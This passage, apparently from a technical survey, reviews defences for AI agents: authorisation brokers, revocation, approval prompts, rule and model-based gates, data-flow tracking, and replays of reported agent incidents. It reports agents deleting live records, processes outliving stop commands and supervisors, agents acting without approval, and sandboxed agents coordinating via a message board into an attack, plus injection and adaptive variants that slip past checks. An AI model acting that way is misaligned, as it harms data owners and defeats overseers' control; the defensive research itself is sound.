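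Giving the two permissions to separate agents isn't enough either. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) notes that a limit on what a sub-agent can fetch doesn't limit what its parent can tell it. Sub-agents can also pass information up to their parents. If the summarising sub-agent puts customers' addresses in its report, the orchestrator can send those addresses out by email, so the gateway's record has to cover the whole chain of agents.

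### Results and costs

Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorisation broker of about 160 lines of code to meet their eight requirements. The table compares it with the other two schemes. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads.

| Scheme | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi | A hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, instead of 8,100 | 2.6 microseconds per decision |
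| Muruaga | Data theft in AgentDojo fell from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to 0% | 99% of decisions within 0.24 milliseconds; task completion 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points lower |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or InjecAgent | Task completion under attack within 4.18 percentage points of the unprotected agents |

The checks take almost no time compared with running a model. The more important drawback is that agents complete fewer legitimate tasks. In Muruaga's test, completion of these tasks fell by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve those actions.

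The 1.5 actions were exactly the ones each simulated task delegated. This shows that the broker enforces a limit, but not that a developer could choose the right one for a real task. Dantuluri and Sundi also tested the broker without a live model.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's run, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. Of 609 such attacks, 18 still succeeded. Fourteen of those succeeded because the attack used the same kind of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

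AgentDojo and InjecAgent test single agents, so they are weak evidence about delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran a smaller set of controlled scenarios, and their gateway blocked every unauthorised call. However, they wrote the benchmark policies themselves and ran each condition only once.

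### Withdrawing permission in mid-task

Suppose the manager tells the orchestrator to refund everyone who received a broken vase, then notices that the list is wrong and cancels. The harness confirms the cancellation, the authorisation server revokes the token and the orchestrator's process ends. But a sub-agent has already put 40 refunds in the payment company's queue, and the company pays them without checking the token again.

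Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a similar case to show that all three signs of success can be present while the task's authority remains valid. Revoking one token may also leave in place another that an agent derived from it. In their tests, a delayed action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed when the service carrying out the action also refused anything under the old authority. These few scripted runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it causes trouble. If a service can't confirm that it has closed off the old authority, their protocol reports the result as unknown rather than as a successful stop.

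Revocation also takes time to spread. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated ten agents in a three-level chain with a network delay. Even the fastest method it tested let about 15 operations through before the revocation reached every agent.

Revoking an agent's permission can also stop work that someone else has validly authorised. The summarising agent may be working for the manager and, separately, for the accountant. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation link, so that an agent with another valid source of authority can continue. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must then switch explicitly to the other source. Otherwise, the manager's cancelled job could continue under the accountant's authority.

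### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe sub-agents that keep running unseen after their orchestrator has ended. They recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. Limits on the number of sub-agents and on their calls would contain the damage in the meantime.

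Current stop commands are an unreliable basis for this. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks without a model and found that in each of them, a tool's action could take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In three frameworks, the same tool stopped properly when its code ran in a form that Python could interrupt. A user who presses "cancel" would have no reason to know which form a tool uses. Khan tested single tools, but an orphaned sub-agent can be worse because it can keep making new calls.

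When Li and colleagues tested coding harnesses, Claude Code's stop command reported success in all five runs, but the background process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its process correctly, and Gemini CLI had no stop command for the model to call.

Credentials can limit the damage when a process doesn't stop. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a child's credential stays valid only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the shop required a proof every minute, an orphaned sub-agent would lose its access after about a minute. It could still issue many refunds in that time, and the scheme would not recall those already in the payment company's queue.

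### Tasks nobody can specify in advance

All these schemes assume that someone can say what a sub-agent needs. Reid and colleagues note that risk assessors normally want a full list of a system's activities before they approve it, and that no such list is possible for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many such agents never get past the trial stage, and those that do often have only narrow, procedural jobs. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the model to work out the steps.

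A narrow, fixed list of permissions blocks legitimate work, as the drop in completed tasks in Muruaga's test suggests. A list broad enough for every task again gives the agent more access than a particular task needs. Surapani and colleagues favour just-in-time permissions, which a system grants only when an agent proposes a particular action. The sub-agent can then start with permission to read complaints, and request access to an order when a complaint refers to it.

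If the orchestrator's model decides whether to grant a request for permission, planted text can mislead it into granting the permission. If a person decides every time, Surapani and colleagues expect fatigue and broad "remember my approval" settings. They suggest narrow tokens for low-risk reading, automatic checks by the receiving service for medium-risk actions, and a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

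The objection is weaker against an upper limit on permissions than against a complete list of them. The shop can't predict which orders the summarising agent will need to look up, but it knows that a summary never requires a refund, so it can rule out refunds without hindering the task. Setting a limit is harder for an agent whose job is to "sort out the complaints", because some complaints do require a refund, and the shop has to decide how large a refund the agent may issue without asking.

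## Checks between the proposed call and its execution

If the shop lets the orchestrator refund up to €50 without approval, a proposed refund of €80 has to wait until a person, a rule or another program has examined and approved it. The harness can hold the call back because it is still only text. The three kinds of check use different information about the call, so they stop different mistakes.

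### Asking a person

Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the risks of agents, recommends that an agent get the user's approval before it changes their data or acts on their behalf. One of its examples is an agent that accidentally emails the wrong "Mike". Only the user knows which Mike they meant, so in principle the user is the best check against a misunderstood request.

The person has to judge from the prompt, which usually shows little more than the text of the call. An employee who sees an address change for order 4471 will notice the mistake only by comparing the order number with the customer's message. If the call starts a script, the prompt may show the script's name but not what it does.

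Users approve nearly all of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report one week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approval off from the start.

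Most calls are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

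The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither point explains why testers caught fewer commands after seeing more prompts.

People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players knew they were looking for threats, whereas a real user may go weeks without seeing one.

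Careful developers also approve actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later can't replace checking the action, because a command that reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others, so awareness alone may not help much. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

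Users who tire of approval prompts also write rules to avoid them. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules cover every program written in Python or another scripting language, which in practice permits almost anything.

Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This may be because plans are rarer and easier to understand, but people may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. The shop therefore has a reason to ask staff about an €80 refund but not about every packing note.

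### Fixed rules for tools and arguments

A rule in the harness applies the same way to every call. The shop could allow an address change only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer. This would stop the change to order 4471 if that order belonged to someone else, but not if the customer had placed both orders and the model picked the wrong one.

Rules can also depend on the task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes two such systems. Progent generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and enforces it on later calls. ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value comes from the user, a source the user has authorised or an authoritative record. Under a rule like ROPE's, the shop's agent could send a refund to the bank account in the customer's record but not to one given in an email.

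SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and the programs can't change it. SEAgent gives each tool five labels:

- what it acts on (local data, outside data or physical devices);
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how sensitive the operation is;
- whether its results are trustworthy;
- whether its results are private.

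While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which user, agent, tool or database has passed information to which. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules and allows the call, denies it or asks the user. One rule denies a call if an earlier tool brought in unchecked outside data and the new call would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. The rule applies however many agents lie between the two tools. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

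In AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, by counting how many tool calls were correct.

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
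| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

These results come from a version of API-Bank that puts each conversation into a single request. When the researchers kept the original conversations and switched on SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, which they describe as modest. Their test with several agents left out the labels and rules, so it doesn't measure how much work the rules would block there.

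SEAgent's two false alarms show how much its decisions depend on the way sources are labelled. In both cases, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. Relabelling would not work as easily for the shop, because its assistant has to read customers' letters and then change orders. If letters were labelled as unchecked, the rule would block every address change requested by letter, but if they were trusted, it would no longer stop instructions planted in them.

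These rules also do little about ordinary mistakes. If the manager asks for one address change and the model leaves out the `WHERE` clause, no outside data is involved, so the rule has nothing to match. SEAgent can also check arguments against text patterns, so a developer could add a rule against that particular statement. But as with shell commands, a different statement could have the same effect.

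### What the tool's code can do

A rule based on a tool's label or description fails if the description is wrong. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a `write_file` tool that saves text to a file, as described, but also reports each call and the length of the text to an outside service. Their system, built at Brown University, examines the code itself:

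1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its source code and lists every effect the code could have. For `write_file`, the list contains a file write and a network transmission.
2. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that receives its settings with every call. The analysis then confirms that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that the tool's code can't alter the settings.
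3. When the model proposes a call, software on the user's side compares the list of effects with the policy for the current task. It either refuses the call or sends it on with suitable settings, such as "write only in the packing-notes folder".

The analysis and the sandbox make up for each other's weaknesses. The analysis has to consider every file name the tool might receive, so on its own it would reject a tool that could write outside the folder, even when the actual call would not. The sandbox checks the actual file name, but it protects nothing if the developer forgot to use it.

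Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded programming sessions, each in a legitimate and a harmful version. In the harmful versions, the agent saved a file in the wrong place, a tool sent out hidden usage data, or the agent published a project containing a secret key.

| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
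| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The table covers only six cases, which the researchers chose themselves, so it demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence of how often it would work. They also supplied a correct policy for each call, which in real use a person would have to write or a model would have to generate. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, but many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse reliably.

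The analysis also covers only the tool's own code. For the shop's `write_database`, it would find that the tool sends text to a database, but not whether the text changes one row or 100,000. It doesn't cover shell commands or web services either. For shell commands, the prototype instead holds back file changes until the command ends, much like the file staging described earlier.

### Following the data

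Data-flow tracking uses information that a call's text doesn't contain, namely where each value came from. It has three steps:

1. When data enters the system, the harness labels it with its source, such as "manager" or "customer's letter".
2. Anything computed from that data takes on its labels, so a summary of a letter still counts as coming from the letter.
3. Before a call runs, the harness checks the labels. It refuses the call if untrusted data would choose the action, or if the call would send data to someone who may not have it.

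The second step is hard with a language model, because any part of the context can influence any part of the output. Once the model has read one letter, everything it writes needs the letter's label. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) and CaMeL, both from 2025, avoid this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the calls.

**One call through CaMeL.** Suppose the manager writes, "Change the address on order 4417 to the one in the customer's letter." The shop has replaced the free-text database tool with `set_address`, which takes one order number and one address. For this request, CaMeL's planning model writes a short program:

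```python
letter = read_letter(4417)
address = extract(letter, "new address")
set_address(4417, address)
```

CaMeL's second model does the extraction. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records the sources of every value and who may read it. When the program reaches `set_address`, the labels could be:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `4417` | Manager | Shop staff |
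| `address` | Customer's letter | Shop staff and the customer |

Suppose the shop's policy says that the order number must come from staff and that the address may come from the letter. Both conditions hold, so the interpreter makes the call. The result changes if the letter or the request is different:

- The letter contains a planted demand for a refund. The planning model never reads it, and the program has no refund step, so nothing happens.
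- The manager asks the assistant to email the address to a contact named in the letter. That contact isn't among the permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.
- The letter is a forgery with a false address. The policy lets letters supply addresses, so the call runs.
- The manager types 4471 by mistake. The number comes from a trusted person, so the call runs.

PFI, by Kim and colleagues, handles the same call with a trusted agent that has full permissions and an untrusted agent that has few or none. The trusted agent receives a placeholder such as `#DATA0` instead of the letter. It asks the untrusted agent for the address, gets back `#DATA1` and calls `set_address` with that placeholder. Because outside data is about to enter a call that the untrusted agent could not make, PFI asks the user first. The prompt shows the data, its source and where it would go.

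PFI can also follow instructions in a document, such as an installation guide, if the trusted agent requests it and the user approves. CaMeL can't do this because it fixes its program before reading the guide that contains the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls such tasks a fundamental limitation of this kind of design.

**Results for PFI.** Kim and colleagues added attacks with false data to AgentDojo and compared PFI with an unprotected agent:

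| Measure | Unprotected agent | PFI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 81.44% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 81.44% | 61.86% |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 12.37% | 61.86% |
| Approval prompts per task | 0 | 1.49 |
| Average time per task | 5.45 seconds | 8.91 seconds |

An agent that asked before every call would have needed 4.11 prompts per task. PFI's result of zero successful attacks depends on the researchers counting every attack that led to a prompt as failed, whether or not a user would have approved it. People approve prompts readily, so some of those attacks would probably succeed in practice. PFI's prompts are rarer and more informative than most, which should help, but the study didn't test this with human participants.

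About three quarters of the lost tasks that the researchers examined failed because the model mishandled outside data, for example by using a placeholder that didn't exist. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle such data better. PFI also used 91% more tokens.

In CaMeL, a fixed program controls which calls can run, but outside data can still supply their arguments. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart-home assistant. The owner asked it to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had put a different ID in the message. CaMeL followed its program exactly and gave the wrong person access.

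Policies on arguments can prevent this, but they also block useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran without its policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. Every attack failed when the policies were on, but the agent completed so few tasks that the paper calls the result a "utility collapse". Even without policies, CaMeL reduced the number of professional tasks that agents completed in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

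*The LLMbda Calculus* also finds that several independently built systems struggle with the same few cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document that an attacker wrote. The labels correctly mark the payment details as coming from outside, but they would mark the details on a genuine bill the same way.

**When a trusted user's request goes wrong.** Suppose the manager asks the assistant to delete all orders from the test database, but the connection leads to the live one. The instruction comes from the manager, no outside text has influenced it, and no data goes to a forbidden recipient. Data-flow tracking therefore allows the call, and the assistant deletes the live orders. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the user's first prompt as one of CaMeL's gaps. Tracking the source of data protects against unauthorized people directing the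 agent, so it can't be expected to catch an authorized user's mistakes.

### A second model as judge

A second model can judge what a call would do and whether the user asked for it, even if whoever wrote the rules did not foresee the call. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with 24 models. Each model receives a proposed call and a list of written rules, such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads credential material", and returns a probability for each rule. Ordinary code then uses these probabilities to allow the call, block it or ask the user.

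Beno's test set has 2,643 invented tool calls with labels for 28 rules. It includes harmless calls that resemble dangerous ones, such as a trial run of a deletion. The main test covered 23 of the rules. One model, Jev 1.14, did much better when each rule came with examples of what it covered and what it didn't:

| Measure | One-sentence rules | Rules with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous properties detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
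| Dangerous calls that triggered none of the right rules | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless calls interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |

With short rules, the false-alarm rate was only 2.49% per rule, but the model checked every call against 23 rules, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the work. Examples improved detection for all 23 models compared. Jev typically answered in 0.12 seconds.

These rates may be better than a real user would get. AI models wrote and labelled the test calls using fuller definitions that the short rules left out. The interruption rate is based on 252 harmless calls. Beno's company also sells a gate of this kind. In a small test with 20 long calls, cutting off everything after the first 16 kilobytes reduced detection from 100% to 65.2% for ten of the models.

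Even a 4.8% false-alarm rate could bring back the problem of too many prompts. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 1,000 calls the gate would interrupt about 48 harmless ones (0.048 × 999) and usually the dangerous one. A user who has found 48 prompts in a row harmless will probably approve the next one too.

Claude Code's auto mode avoids most of these prompts by blocking a suspicious call and letting the agent look for another way. It returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A quick first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in real use at the company. A slower second pass reconsidered only the flagged calls and reduced this to 0.4%. However, in a sample of just 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second pass raised the share of dangerous calls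 that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the improvement.

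The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for planted text or a persuasive agent to mislead the judge. It also means the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up an order number or made it up. If the agent makes a call for order 4471, the judge could notice the error if the customer had typed 4417 in the chat, but not if the number came from a letter the agent had opened with a tool.

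Sub-agents need an additional check because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the work, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the sub-agent returns its results.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with invented cases, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, no planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded with the check switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. A similar check in Codex made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

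Kiro applies fixed rules first, and a model reviews only the calls that no rule covers. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions. The model approved roughly 97% of the rest without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Giri and Raina point out that this review doesn't limit what a shell command can access once it runs, so Kiro also offers a sandbox.

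In the earlier calculation for the shop, with the owner login and a missing `WHERE` in 1% of calls, the expected damage was 1,000 rows per call. If a person stopped 13.6% of these statements, as in Anthropic's experiment, it would fall to 864 rows. If a judging model stopped 89%, it would fall to 110. These are rough estimates because the experiment used other commands. A login that can change only one row at a time reduced the expected damage to 0.01 rows per call without any check.

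A judging model might also catch the deletion in the wrong database, but only if the harness told it where the connection leads. Beno's rules include one for changes to live systems, yet the command to delete all orders can be identical for the test database and the live one. If the assistant's login worked only on the test database, the live database would refuse the connection, even if the manager, the agent and the judge all got the database wrong.

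## Reported incidents rebuilt as controlled experiments

Each of these checks was tested with its own tasks, models and definition of harm, and researchers had invented many of the dangerous calls. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) starts from public reports of harm instead. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline with made-up data and puts current models in the same situation. It then removes the reported cause and runs the models again to see whether the harm stops.

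### Checking the reports first

A report can be wrong even about whether an agent did the damage. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread to other outlets, including Tom's Hardware, which ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

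*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating a loss on its own programme, so the inquiry wasn't independent, but the case is no longer good evidence about agents.

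Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records, including the television case, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

### The Replit deletion as an experiment

ROGUE-AI treats a report as a causal claim with five parts. For the Replit deletion, they are:

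- the task *T*, which is to repair the search function of a demo application;
- the environment *E*, a code repository during a code freeze;
- the hazard *H*, a set of tests that uses the live database;
- the action *a*\*, running those tests;
- the harm *h*, the loss of 1,206 live records.

The test set-up recreates a table in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes the records. The matched control has the same task and the same code freeze, but its tests use a temporary database. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference in the probability of harm:

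τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here, do(*H*) means that the researchers put the hazard in place, and do(¬*H*) means that they left it out. They run the model several times in each version and estimate the effect as the difference between the two shares of harmful sessions. After each session, they use ordinary code to check the database for harm and do not rely on the agent's own account.

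Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them, even in 60 further sessions. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In SaaStr's account of the original session, the agent deleted the database after some queries returned no results, whereas in the rebuild it runs a set of tests. The experiment supports the claim that a shared database endangers live data during routine work, but it can't show why the original agent acted as it did.

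AI agents also did most of the building. Each replication cost $3.28 on average, including the runs of the five models. Before those runs, a scripted "reckless" agent had to cause harm in the incident version but not in any of the controls. A model from a different company checked each build for pressure or hints that weren't in the report.

In a test, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only six of its rebuilds matched those versions on whether the harm recurred. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

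### Most of the real-world harm had no attacker

Of the 253 incidents, 199 were suitable for rebuilding. The researchers had to be able to verify the incident, trace the harm to the agent's own decision and reproduce it without training a model. They left out incidents in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

The 199 included 72 cases of real-world harm and 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on finished products. The rest came from vendors' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. But 62 of the 72 cases of real-world harm had no attacker, and only two were prompt injection.

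In 23 of those 72 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or recipient. In another 21, the cause was unchecked authority, meaning the agent took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases.

Language models assigned these labels. When another model labelled the 72 cases again without seeing the first labels, its labels matched the first ones on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases and on the cause in 55. The finding about attackers is therefore more reliable than the finding that wrong targets were the cause slightly more often than unchecked authority.

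The share of incidents without an attacker also depends on what a catalogue includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, 184 of which involved actual harm. Of these, 87 (47%) were safety failures without an attacker, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI's set. The registry goes back to 2022 and includes cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output, which probably explains part of the gap.

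### How often current models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models three times in every version. The table shows the percentage of sessions that ended in harm. The rows for causes overlap with the rows for attackers, and the table omits some causes.

| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
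|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the hazard | 108 | 19 | 33 | 31 | 18 | 25 |
| All, controls | 108 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No attacker | 48 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 20 | 24 |
| Attacker | 60 | 13 | 37 | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Untrusted instructions | 43 | 0 | 28 | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| Malicious or altered components | 13 | 62 | 67 | 62 | 49 | 73 |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29 | 43 | 44 | 32 | 43 |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |

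The models almost never caused harm without the hazard, so the tasks alone were not dangerous. Every incident version contains a hazard that had already made an agent go wrong or been used in a demonstrated attack, so the rates don't show how often everyday work goes wrong.

For all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions, the category that covers prompt injection. But malicious components, such as a mail server that secretly adds a recipient to each message, caused the most harm of any category. They can do damage as soon as the agent uses them, so a model that ignores planted instructions may still be vulnerable. When they are included, replications with an attacker caused more harm than those without one for three of the five models.

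Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but the five main models did so in only 57 (53%). The researchers then reproduced it in 39 of the remaining 51. In 23 of those, they did so just by switching to older or weaker models. For the other 16, they changed the replication or ran it further, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the incident report had left out.

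Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. So the situation predicts harm much better than which of these models runs the agent. But the 2% is an average over very different situations, and in the Replit rebuild the choice of model mattered a great deal.

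### Running the harmful step again

To test whether the harm was bad luck, the researchers returned 208 harmful sessions to the point just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose its next step five times. Only 14 sessions were rare slips, in which the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five attempts and in none of three more. In most of the others, the model would probably have made the same mistake again from that point.

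This doesn't make a whole session predictable, because the model may not reach that point every time. In one rebuild, GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 sessions that all began the same way.

The researchers also changed one element at a time before the harmful step. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note in the same place did not. A session could have several causes:

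- In 63 sessions, the task asked for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent.
- In 53, the agent had never seen the hazard, and a warning either early or late reduced the harm.
- In 32, repeating the rule in the user's message reduced the harm.
- In 13, the agent was following an attacker's text.

At least one change worked in 118 sessions. In another 42, the model saw a warning just before the step and still took the step in at least four of five attempts, and no other change helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those 42 sessions. Another 14 sessions were slips, and the remaining 34 have no clear explanation.

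### Warnings that name the consequence

A second experiment reran whole sessions with one element changed. The researchers added notes after the tools' outputs, changed the user's message or offered the agent a safer way to do the task. Each model worked on the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of its three main runs, so the starting rates of harm were high.

| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
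|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83–98% |
| Note that names the hazard only | 58–82% |
| Note that names the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The note describing the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for every model. In the Replit rebuild, this note was a warning that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions when given the note. Repeating the rule helped much less, perhaps because an agent can accept a code freeze and still not realise that running a test will violate the freeze.

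In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool's output had shown the hazard before the agent acted. For example, one output listed empty iCloud placeholders, which the agent copied before deleting the originals. According to the model that judged the transcripts, the agent didn't name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

The researchers could write a warning about the hazard because they had put it there. Developers can also write warnings about familiar dangers. For example, the shop's `write_database` tool could include a warning that it connects to the live database and that deletions are permanent. But nobody can write a warning about a danger they haven't thought of, and even with the best warning, at least one model still caused harm in 62% of sessions.

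### Agents that found a message board

One experiment recreated a reported incident to test how agents start to influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that should have been isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later read the agents' messages and found that an agent with an impossible task had opened a message board, which about 1,200 agents used. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no attacker was directing them.

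Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task that needed a key they didn't have. A line in the configuration listed a message board. Of the 35 agents without the key, 11 asked for it on the board, the first after about a minute. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

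In a larger run whose prompt had a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. That run also included a sentence about scoring that was missing from the original reports, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The agents never got their keys, because no key holder opened the board. The researchers advise keeping shared services out of such sandboxes.

### Comparing the defences

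The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident report or the vendor's later fix. For some of these, they wrote an adaptive variant, designed to produce the same harmful result in a form the defence may not recognise. The table gives totals across the five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
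| Checks on tools | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Checks on tools worked until the action took a different form. One check scanned messages between agents for account balances, so the adaptive variant used a request for the balances as an attached spreadsheet, which the check didn't scan. In another replication, a website's list of forbidden paths protected some data. When the researchers put the data at a path missing from the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.

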